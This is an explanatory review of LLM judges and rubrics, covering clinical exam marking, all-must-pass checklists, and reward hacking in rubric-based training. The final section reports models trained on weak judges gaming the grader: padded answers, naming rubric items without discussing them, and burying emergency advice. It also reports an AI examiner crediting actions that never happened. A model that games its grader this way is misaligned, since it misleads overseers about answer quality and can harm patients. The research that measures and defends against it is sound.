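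The same study gives a reason not to treat agreement between AI judges, including in Lin's results, as proof of accuracy. It included Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. On all seven sets with graded scales, Jev and the LLM judges agreed more closely with one another than with the human labels. On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if their errors had been independent, and adding more judges does little to correct errors they all make.

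### Biases of overall verdicts

Lin summarizes earlier research which found that LLM judges comparing two answers can be biased toward the longer one, the one in a particular position, or the one from their own model family. Judges that give scores can also bunch them together, so that good and mediocre answers get almost the same score. The newer studies provide direct evidence that a marking scheme reduces bunching, but not that it reduces the other three problems.

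Among answers to the same question, Lin's judges tended to give longer ones higher marks, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. The judges may have preferred length itself, or the longer answers may have covered more of what the question asked for. Lin favours the second explanation because Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's but earned almost the same average mark, 87.5% against 86.8%. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive. If Sonnet's answers were somewhat worse, a preference for length could have hidden the difference, and there were no human marks to check against.

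A more direct test of whether graders favor length is to add text without adding content. Zhang added a sentence of filler to small samples of answers, and the verdict changed in no more than 10% of cases, whether the grader used the holistic rubric or split the answer into parts. But the sentence's wording made it clear that it was filler, so it was easy to ignore. A checklist can also give longer answers an advantage, which is why OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length.

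Zhang also had two judges pick the better of two answers, then swapped the order. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its choice on one of 25 ASQA questions, and no choices changed in the other five tests. However, one answer in each pair was a copy of the reference and the other was incomplete or false. Order is more likely to matter when the answers are equally good. Scoring one answer at a time avoids the problem, whether the judge uses a checklist or gives an overall score.

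In Lin's experiment, Luna gave answers from its own model family 87.4% on average and Sonnet's answers 88.6%. Sonnet gave Luna's answers 86.1% and its own family's 86.4%. Both judges scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, but the difference was smaller when Sonnet was the judge, whereas a preference for one's own family would have made it larger. Lin reports this comparison only for judges that had the marking scheme, so it doesn't show that the scheme removed a bias. The experiment also included only one model from each family.

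Six of Lin's questions came without published criteria, and five of those had no official answer either. The standard deviation of the marks on these questions was 4.3% of full marks, compared with 22% to 28% on the others, and the judges' agreement, measured by the ICC, was only 0.466. The judges disagreed no more than usual in absolute terms, but the marks were so close together that this disagreement was large relative to the differences between answers. With the same disagreement and a standard deviation of 22%, the ICC would have been about 0.96.

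Those questions were mostly essays, so question type could also have caused the bunching. The 12-question experiment avoids this problem by using the same questions throughout. On the five questions where the judges had clearly separated the writers, they separated them just as well with only the official answer. Without that answer, the typical spread fell to 68% of its level with the full scheme.

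Criteria didn't help with the essays. The judges had 26 defined marks but put all six writers' essays within 4% of one another. The writers may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. The essays by learners of English are a clearer example, because people had marked them. People put 36.3% of their verdicts in the top two of five levels, while none of the three LLM judges put more than 4.2% there when judging one criterion at a time. Written descriptions of the levels weren't enough to make the judges use the whole scale.

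### AI marking of clinical examinations

Studies in which AI marks medical students allow a more direct comparison with human examiners, but most are small and few use a real examination. *Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* (2025) is an exception, using videos of 196 students in an end-of-year OSCE in Turkey. Three human examiners and two AI models, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, marked four practical skills with the same checklists. The AI models gave higher average scores for three of the four skills. The largest gap was for tying a square knot, where the AI models averaged 16.07 points and the humans 10.44.

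The human and AI markers agreed better on steps they could see than on steps they had to hear. In basic life support, for example, students could earn credit for checking that the scene was safe by saying so aloud. The examiner in the room gave an average of 0.96 points for this step, while the AI models gave averages of 2.00 and 1.89. The human examiners also disagreed with each other, as one who marked from video gave an average of 1.51.

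Two smaller studies scored the same performances using both specific items and broader judgments. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 92 medical students in Beijing interview a virtual patient aloud. A faculty member and the model DeepSeek-V3 each gave up to 50 points for information gathering, using about 40 checklist items, and up to 50 for communication, using ten broader criteria. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, three clinicians and an AI examiner marked four consultations in which a chatbot acted as the doctor. They graded items specific to each station on a three-point scale and gave an overall grade.

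Two other studies tested only checklists. Dion, Cardenas-Mancera and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal artificial intelligence assessment of simulated cardiac arrest performance*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark six scripted videos on a total of 84 yes-or-no items. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to mark 67 dialogues from 14 stations.

*Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 40 interviews by Japanese residents. GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3.0 Pro and two educators rated each interview from 1 to 6 on six broad aspects. In *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (Takahashi, Shikino and colleagues, 2026), two OpenAI models and five physicians rated 25 aspects of seven interviews.

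| Study | AI and humans, separate items | AI and humans, ratings | Humans with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | ICC 0.54 | ICC 0.29 | – |
| *AI-simulated clinical consultations* | Kappa 0.39 | Same overall grade as most clinicians in 1 of 4 cases | Kappa 0.33 (items) |
| Dion and colleagues | Kappa 0.62 | – | Kappa 0.78 |
| *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* | ICC 0.41 | – | – |
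| Hirosawa and colleagues | – | ICC 0.04 and 0.22 | ICC 0.14 |
| Takahashi and colleagues | – | Correlations 0.90 and 0.87 | ICC 0.38 |

The studies used different statistics and tasks, so comparisons are safest within a row. The high correlations in the last row come from only seven interviews, so a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.99. Takahashi and colleagues give a narrower interval, 0.78 to 0.96, apparently because they counted the 25 rated aspects instead of the seven people.

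The Beijing study has the most useful direct comparison. The ICC between AI and faculty marks was higher for the information-gathering checklist (0.54) than for the global ratings of communication (0.29), but in points the AI was closer to faculty on communication. After allowing for differences between faculty raters, 95% of the gaps between AI and faculty marks should fall in a range 6.0 points wide for communication and 10.3 points wide for information gathering. Faculty gave nearly everyone high marks for communication, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points out of 50, compared with 2.9 for information gathering. So little variation lowers the ICC even if two markers are close. The low ICC mainly means that neither the AI's nor the faculty's communication marks were much use for telling students apart.

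*Can artificial intelligence outperform experts in assessing clinical skills?* (Wang and Wang, 2026) compared AI and expert marks at two student competitions in China. Agreement was 0.92 for putting in a breathing tube but only 0.20 for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). The AI systems for these two skills used sensors, not LLM judges. Experts' marks out of 100 varied less for CPR (standard deviation 5.7) than for the breathing tube (17.5), which probably explains part of the difference in agreement. For taking a history, agreement was 0.40, and the AI marked students about eight points lower than the experts did.

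Disagreement between human raters also limits how closely any AI can match their scores. Hirosawa and colleagues compared the models with scores that the two educators had agreed on through discussion. Before the discussion, the ICC between the educators was 0.14, and one rated the residents an average of 1.12 points higher than the other. Gemini's agreement of 0.22 with the final scores is poor, but another educator might not have done better.

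Both models were stricter than the educators. GPT-5.2 gave an average of 3.68 and Gemini 4.09, while the educators gave 5.18. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, an older model, ChatGPT-4, was more lenient than physicians on four of six similar ratings. A school that corrects for one model's strictness therefore can't assume the same correction will suit the next model.

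That older comparison was also uneven, because the physicians watched videos while ChatGPT-4 read only transcripts and notes. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) found that text was enough to score 26 of the 28 aspects on a standard rating scale for medical interviews, but not the pace of the interview or the student's non-verbal encouragement of the patient. Examiners who give a single global rating may consider both without mentioning them.

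Agreement also depends on the type of station. In the French study, agreement on checklists rose from 0.41 to 0.85 when the researchers left out stations that involved tasks other than talking with the patient, such as interpreting documents.

Even with a checklist, an AI examiner can give credit for things that never happened. In the cardiac arrest videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro recognized 98% of the actions that the team leader performed but only 58% of the omissions. It always detected when nobody had assigned roles to the team, but it often missed omissions that involved timing or sequence. In one video, the team leader was slow to give an electric shock, and the model gave credit for an immediate shock in four of its six attempts at grading. It sometimes gave credit even when its explanation mentioned a delay, and sometimes described actions, with timestamps, that weren't in the video.

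A checklist tells an AI judge what to look for, but the judge still has to notice when an item is missing. That is easier in a short written answer than in a ten-minute video. The model that Dion and colleagues used is no longer available, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also suggest writing exact times into the checklist items and requiring the AI to give time-stamped evidence for each tick. An examiner could then check that moment in the recording and catch actions that the AI invented or that were performed too late.

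## Why do two reasonable AI checklists pass different answers?

Two sensible-looking checklists for the same task can disagree about nearly every good answer, mainly because they require different things. If an answer must meet every criterion to pass, one unnecessary requirement can make most good answers fail, whichever model judges them.

### One task, two checklists

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this with security reports on 12 invented company cloud systems. Each system had two planted security problems and several minor weaknesses that a report could mention or leave out. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and no logs recorded who had opened it. Each system had two correct reports and four flawed ones. Of the flawed reports, one missed a problem, one invented a problem, one put a problem in the wrong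 place and one exaggerated the danger.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a full description of the system, a report and a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, or *checks*. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check. One checklist had six checks per system, written by hand to fit the planted problems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other, with twelve checks per system, from the descriptions alone.

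| Checklist | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written checks | 95.8% | 100% |
| Twelve generated checks | 4.2% | 100% |

Changing the judge barely mattered. With Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet or Opus as the judge, the hand-written checks passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, while the generated checks passed 0% to 4.2%. Rewriting each checklist as a paragraph also made little difference.

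The generated checks required content that the task did not. For the payroll system, one check was whether the report recommended turning off public access, and another covered resource locks, which prevent accidental deletion. A security manager might well want both. Opus was asked for checks to decide whether a report was correct but wasn't told what a correct report had to contain, so its checklist was a reasonable guess at an unstated standard. The person who wrote the other checks by hand knew the standard, so this comparison doesn't show that people generally write better checklists than models do.

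The choice of judge mattered much more when the standard was vague. The researchers also had the judges score reports from 1 to 5 on three broad qualities, and a report needed top marks to pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%, a wider gap than the one between Examiner X and the other physicians. All three are Claude models, and judges from different companies may differ more. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found in *Learning to Judge* that older models applied their own criteria consistently but agreed less well with one another.

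Without any checklist, the judges were too lenient. Asked only whether each report was correct, all three passed every correct report, but of the 12 reports that missed a problem, Sonnet passed all 12, Haiku 10 and Opus 9. Lin's judges had done well with an official answer and no criteria, but these judges had a description of the system instead, which lists the facts without showing which ones a report must mention.

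### How false failures add up

Requiring a yes on every check is a conjunctive rule, so false failures add up as they do with essential actions in an OSCE. Suppose each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct answers. If the errors are independent, the share of correct answers that pass is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

If the errors all fell on the same answers, 95% would still pass, and if they never overlapped, only 50% would.

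Asgari and colleagues found that multiplying the checks' separate pass rates for each system predicted the overall pass rate to within two percentage points. That isn't strong evidence that the checks are independent, because a single check that fails every correct report makes both the prediction and the result zero.

A checklist can get longer without failing more correct answers. Going from two hand-written checks to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8%. By contrast, even the four generated checks that Opus had ranked most important passed only 20.8% of correct reports.

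One remedy is to allow a single failed check. In the ten-check example, the share of correct answers that pass rises to

$$0.95^{10} + 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.91.$$

On a larger set of 108 reports, scored with another generated checklist of four to ten checks per system, this tolerance raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. But it would make the hand-written checklist for the payroll system pass four of the five flawed reports it caught in that set, because those four each failed only one check.

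*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from changing how criteria were weighted and grouped. The two results are compatible, because changing the weights in a sum usually has a small effect, as it did for OSCE checklists, but allowing one miss under an all-must-pass rule means that a single failure no longer fails the whole answer.

Some current tests of AI models pass an answer only if it meets every criterion. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests work with professional spreadsheets, ranks models by the share of attempts that pass under this rule. It has 791 criteria for 70 tasks, or about 11 per task. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, about one perfect attempt in ten would fail. *FinFIRST* (2026), which tests financial research, reports the share of criteria met, a weighted score and a strict pass rate, so readers can see how much the choice of rule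 affects the results.

### Results with human labels

The researchers had decided themselves which security reports were correct, so they checked the result against other people's judgments using RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people marked claims in AI-written texts that the source didn't support. Half of the 160 texts they chose were *faithful*, meaning they had no such claims. Opus wrote ten general checks in order of importance, and Sonnet judged the texts.

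| Standard given to the judge | Faithful texts passed | Unfaithful texts caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (overall verdict) | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| Top three checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Top six checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| All ten checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

One of the ten checks, which forbade inferences beyond what the source directly supported, failed more than half of the faithful answers to questions. For example, one question asked why Oracle had two chief executives. The source passages reported that its founder had stepped down and named two successors. An answer gave this as the reason, and the human annotators accepted it. The judge failed it on two checks, apparently because the passages never state the reason outright.

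The judge passed 75.0% of faithful texts when the same ten checks were written as one paragraph. It could then weigh a slight inference against the rest of the text, much as an examiner does when giving a global rating. The paragraph format hadn't helped with the security reports, probably because it is clear when advice is missing, while a slight inference is a borderline case.

The judge missed many omissions in the security reports when giving an overall verdict, but here that verdict was almost as good as the best checklist. This is probably because a faithful text was allowed to leave things out, so the judge only had to check what was there. The result fits Zhang's finding that a list of required points helps most when omissions count as faults.

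Extra checks did less harm on SummEdits, a dataset of conversation summaries. With ten checks instead of an overall verdict, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 91.1% to 76.7%, but the share of inconsistent ones caught rose from 76.0% to 83.6%.

### Why accuracy can hide a strict checklist

Developers often test a judge on answers with planted mistakes, so most of the test set is flawed. If a share $p$ of the set is flawed, the judge's accuracy is

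$$p \times (\text{flawed caught}) + (1-p) \times (\text{correct passed}).$$

A judge that failed everything would be 90% accurate on a set that was 90% flawed. On the larger set of security reports, the two checklists' rates imply these accuracies:

| Checklist | Correct passed | Flawed caught | Accuracy if 90% are flawed | Accuracy if half are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 97.2% | 83.3% | 84.7% | 90.3% |
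| Generated | 5.6% | 98.6% | 89.3% | 52.1% |

The generated checklist looks better on the mostly flawed set, even though it rejects nearly every good report. The hand-written checklist caught fewer flawed reports than before because the larger set included, for each system, a new problem that its checks didn't cover.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by the average of the two rates, which doesn't depend on how many answers are flawed. The reason is clearest when a developer uses the judge to compare models. Let $c$ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes, $f$ the share of flawed answers that it passes, and $\pi$ the share of a model's answers that are really correct. The model's measured pass rate is

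$$c\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (c-f)\pi,$$

so the judge shrinks any real difference between two models by the factor $c-f$. This factor, known as Youden's J, rises and falls with balanced accuracy. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 50%. With the hand-written checklist, $c-f$ is 0.805 and the 30-point difference becomes about 24 points. With the generated checklist, $c-f$ is 0.042 and the difference becomes 1.3 points, which would be easy to mistake for noise.

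### Which check is responsible?

A developer who finds that a checklist is too strict needs to know which checks to remove. Counting how often each check fails an answer can mislead, because several checks may fail the same answer. Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility equally among the checks that an answer failed, so if it failed $n$ checks, each gets a share of $1/n$. The share counts as credit if the answer was flawed and as blame if it was correct.

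This equal split is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. If we add the checks to an empty checklist in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail when we add the first check in $F$, and each check in $F$ is equally likely to be first.

Suppose a checklist has three checks for answers to the user whose father has chest pain. Check A requires the answer to tell the user to call emergency services, B to explain that the symptoms can mean a heart attack, and C to give advice on a healthier diet.

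| Answer | Correct or flawed | Failed checks | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | 1 |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | 1/2 |
| 3 | Flawed | A, B, C | 1/3 |
| 4 | Correct | C | 1 |

A gets $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 \approx 1.83$ of credit, B gets 0.83 and C gets 0.33. These add up to 3, the number of flawed answers caught. C also gets all the blame for failing the correct answer.

A also has a *unique catch*, because only A failed answer 1. Without A, that answer would pass. Removing B would change no verdict, and the only effect of removing C would be to let the correct answer pass. So the developer should keep A and drop C. B looks unnecessary on these four answers, but it might be the only check that catches some flaw they don't contain.

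### When models revise their own checklists

Developers also ask models to improve checklists by looking for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues had models do this for four rounds, starting with the hand-written security checks. With Opus's revisions, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. It also fell to 5.6% with Haiku's revisions, and to 63.9% with Sonnet's. The models mainly added requirements that reports advise how to fix the problems. Across the 12 systems, the number of checks requiring such advice rose from one to between 11 and 13.

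The researchers showed Opus 36 reports that humans had marked pass or fail and had it revise a generated checklist once. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to about 83%, and the checklist still rejected the flawed ones. Opus had removed the requirement that reports give advice and added a check on whether they mentioned every other real weakness. In the larger set, the new check flagged all 12 reports that omitted the additional weakness.

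Further review without labels undid much of this. Opus deleted the new check, in one case calling it "vague". The share of those 12 reports caught then fell to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another. Sonnet replaced the check with a list of expected items, which couldn't catch an unexpected omission. Haiku wrote the supposed answer into the check for several systems.

The models deleted 186 checks across all revisions of the security checklists. Of these, 78 had caught something no other check caught, and only two had wrongly failed a correct report. The models kept most of the checks that had wrongly failed correct reports.

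Having a model write its own tests didn't expose the problem. In a separate trial, the model wrote 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict, and a judge then applied the checklist to them. The judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on 71 or 72 reports in every round, but the checklist still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The tests missed this because the model's good test reports included the advice that its checks wrongly required.

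Revision also made the checklist stricter on RAGTruth. The earlier version, learned from labels, accepted small errors in minor details. One round of review removed this exemption, and the share of faithful texts that passed fell from 71.4% to 46.4%. A strict editor might also reject the texts that no longer passed, but the people who labelled them had judged them faithful.

### Controls on revision

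The safest simple rule was to let the model delete or merge checks but never add or tighten them. This did no lasting harm to the security checklists and little on RAGTruth, but on SummEdits it lowered the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4% to 70.6%. The researchers also tested four controls that accept or reject the model's changes.

| Control | Rule | Result on the security reports |
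|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Reject the whole revision if results on labelled reports get worse | Accepted one revision that cut correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% on other systems |
| Freeze | Protect checks that came from people or labels, and block new checks that fail over half of all reports | Let in new checks that failed fewer reports, cutting correct reports passed to 83.3% in one run |
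| Credit and blame | Keep checks with unique catches, and block new ones that fail correct reports | Lost the check for other weaknesses, because each system had only one report that showed its value |
| Freeze with credit and blame | Apply both sets of rules | Stayed close to the starting results in nine of ten runs |

On RAGTruth, 71.4% of faithful texts passed with the combined control, compared with 48.2% after two rounds without it. On SummEdits, the control recovered only about half of the loss.

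These results show that the controls can prevent most of the damage, but leaving the checklist alone would prevent all of it. A controlled revision was clearly better than the starting checklist in only one run, on RAGTruth. A developer with a good checklist therefore has little reason to revise it automatically without new labels to learn from. The evidence is fairly narrow, since Claude models did all the writing, revising and judging, and each security test had only 24 to 36 correct reports.

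Two other methods had more success by testing checklists on example answers. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from a strong model and a weak one, removed criteria that the weak model met clearly more often than the strong one, and added criteria for flaws that the rubric had missed. After two rounds, the correlation between rankings from generated rubrics and those from expert-written ones rose from 0.364 to 0.428.

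In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write bad answers that met every criterion, then revised the rubric to catch them. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that puts Paris in Asia. The revised rubrics scored the better of two answers higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics generated in one step.

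These gains don't contradict the findings of Asgari and colleagues, because both methods were judged by how well they ranked answers. A needless criterion that no answer meets lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes every answer fail if passing requires meeting all the criteria.

### Expert-written and generated checklists

The largest advantage for human-written checklists comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*. Seven AI judges chose the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs, with no rubric, with one they wrote themselves, or with one written by people who hadn't seen the answers. Three of the judges scored:

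| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For all seven judges, human-written rubrics beat the rubrics the judges generated themselves by 22 to 28 points. In one pair, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed a 3% rate beat one that asked for it.

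The researchers chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary answers. Generated rubrics still helped every judge in this test, but Chen and colleagues cite a result in which simple generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on another set of paired answers.

Generated rubrics can also be lenient. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics for judging whether AI agents had reproduced the experiments in research papers. The generated rubrics were often too detailed but tended to give high scores. Relevant examples may help, since *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote rubrics more like those of human experts when given rubrics for similar questions.

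Experts also disagree with one another. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians wrote separate rubrics for each of 823 cases. An LLM judge used the rubrics to score notes by an AI system that turns recorded consultations into medical records. Each rubric first had to score the note its author thought best above the one its author thought worst.

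The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, a tau of $\tau$ means that two rubrics put $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs in the same order. The median tau between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.55 for the first version of the AI system, which means about 78% of pairs were in the same order. The median between a clinician's rubric and a generated one was 0.39, or about 70% of pairs.

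By the fifth version, the clinicians' rubrics agreed less well with each other (0.38) than with the generated ones (0.45), partly because most notes now scored near the maximum and there was little difference between them to rank. Shah and colleagues also credit improvement in the generated rubrics, but a change in the notes is a more likely explanation because they report generating only one rubric per case. The company that makes the AI system funded the study.

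A generated rubric cost about $0.02, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. Shah and colleagues recommend generated rubrics for routine testing and clinicians' rubrics as the standard for checking the generated ones. Two clinicians can set different standards for the same case, so a developer would still need them to agree on what a good note must contain.

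## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its grader?

Training a model on a grader's marks usually improves its answers at first. With more training, the marks can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, because the model has found easier ways to earn marks. Researchers have found this problem, called reward hacking, with both checklists and overall verdicts. Checklists have still done better in most direct comparisons, but the benefit seems to come from showing the judge a checklist, and adding up the items one by one can do harm.

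### One training step

In *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, developers train a model with its score against a rubric as the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way, in steps that most later studies share:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same prompt. They differ because a model picks its words partly at random.
2. An LLM judge marks every answer against the prompt's rubric, and a program turns the marks into a reward between 0 and 1.
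3. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt.
4. It adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.
5. The process repeats with new prompts, usually for several hundred steps.

The comparison in step 3 gives each answer an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Suppose a model writes four answers to the user whose father has chest pain. As before, the emergency advice is worth 4 points out of 10 and the other three criteria are worth 2 each.

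| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Meets one minor criterion | 0.2 | −1.41 |
| Meets two minor criteria | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only tells the user to call emergency services | 0.4 | 0 |
| Meets all three minor criteria but omits the emergency advice | 0.6 | 1.41 |

Training makes the last answer more likely, even though that answer omits the most important advice. Dividing by $\sigma$ also magnifies small differences. If 15 of 16 answers tie and one scores higher, that answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, whether the difference is a hundredth of a point or half a point.

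A test of the judge before training can therefore miss a fault that later affects training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge too generous. This would lower the judge's accuracy in a test by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a training run of 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, produces 153,600 answers. The phrase would appear in about 150 of them by chance alone, and each time it earned extra reward, training would make it more common.

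### Judges that give too much credit

A model's reward can rise without its answers improving if the judge credits criteria the answers don't meet, or if the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested for these faults separately. They looked for judge errors by having a stronger panel apply the same rubric to the same answers, and for gaps in the rubric by having strong judges compare answers both with the rubric and without it.

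The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they found the criteria that the training judge had newly credited on 300 test prompts. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three members of the panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected.

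| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge is better evidence of reward hacking than any of these figures alone. A judge that marks inconsistently will newly credit some criteria by mistake even if the model hasn't changed, so the strong judge's 15–21% may be mostly ordinary marking errors. In a test on the untrained model's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria, which gave little warning of the 65%.

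HealthBench scores showed that the judge's errors affected the answers. With the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed near that level. Two larger models trained with the weak judge showed the same increase in wrongly credited criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to describe and sort 53,447 of these errors, and found three main kinds. The examples below are invented.

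| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires advice to call emergency services and stay with the father, and the answer gives only the first |
| Credit for something only implied | 34.6% | The criterion requires an explanation that the symptoms can mean a heart attack, and the answer says only that they are serious |
| Credit for something similar | 29.4% | The criterion requires advice to call emergency services now, and the answer suggests seeing a doctor soon |

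The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that contain two requirements might prevent some errors of the first kind, whichever judge a developer uses.

The weak judge's scores rose almost to the end of training, so they couldn't show when to stop. The researchers found a warning sign that didn't require a panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose while the model was learning what good answers contain, and stalled or fell when the panel's scores did. The likelihood and the panel's scores correlated at 0.91 or higher in each run.

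### Rubrics that leave something out

A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. On 500 medical prompts, the panel compared the original model with the one trained under the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The average scores without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
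|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should include and 8.6% to being correct or avoiding faults. It is much easier to list what a good answer mentions than every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

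The comparison without the rubric was somewhat tilted against long answers. The judges scored the listed qualities before giving an overall score, so their verdicts were close to domain-based ratings. They were also told to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. The factual correctness scale was based on the number of false claims, so an answer nearly three times as long would lose marks even if its claims were just as reliable. That seems to be roughly what happened. As answers to a prompt met more of the criteria for including things, they made more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

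Additional false claims can still harm a patient, and the fall in relevance doesn't depend on counting false claims. But on HealthBench prompts, the overall score fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, so the damage may usually be smaller than the 85.8% and 78.4% suggest. Each configuration was also trained only once.

### Why a sum rewards easy items

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical prompts with a summed rubric, and measured its coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* was its HealthBench score on the criteria written for each prompt. *Appropriateness* was its score on the criteria that HealthBench's physicians had agreed on for use across many prompts, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Neither set of criteria was used in training.

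Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One criterion was that the answer not bury the referral in a long text.

With positive weights, the expected reward under a sum is

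$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that an answer meets criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Raising any $p_i$ by a given amount earns the same reward for the same weight, however hard it is to do. A reminder to drink water can therefore earn as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance. OSCE candidates who ask unnecessary questions in case they earn marks are responding to the same incentive.

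The researchers checked this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and seeing how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

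Under the sum, an answer could lose its key advice, name one extra item and still score about six points higher. Grouping removed the reward for naming things, but neither method penalized the missing advice much. Many of the untrained model's answers may already have failed the group that contained that advice.

### Criteria that must hold together

Grouping is a form of conjunctive scoring. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the group is worth $W$ points and its criteria are independent, raising $p_i$ by a small amount $\Delta$ adds

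$$\Delta \times W \times \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

points, where the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose three criteria are worth 2 points each, and training raises the chance of meeting one of them by 10 percentage points. Under a sum, this always earns 0.2 points. In a group worth 6 points, it earns only 0.05 if the chance of meeting each of the others is 30%, but 0.49 if it is 90%. Scattered easy items therefore earn little, and completing a group earns a lot.

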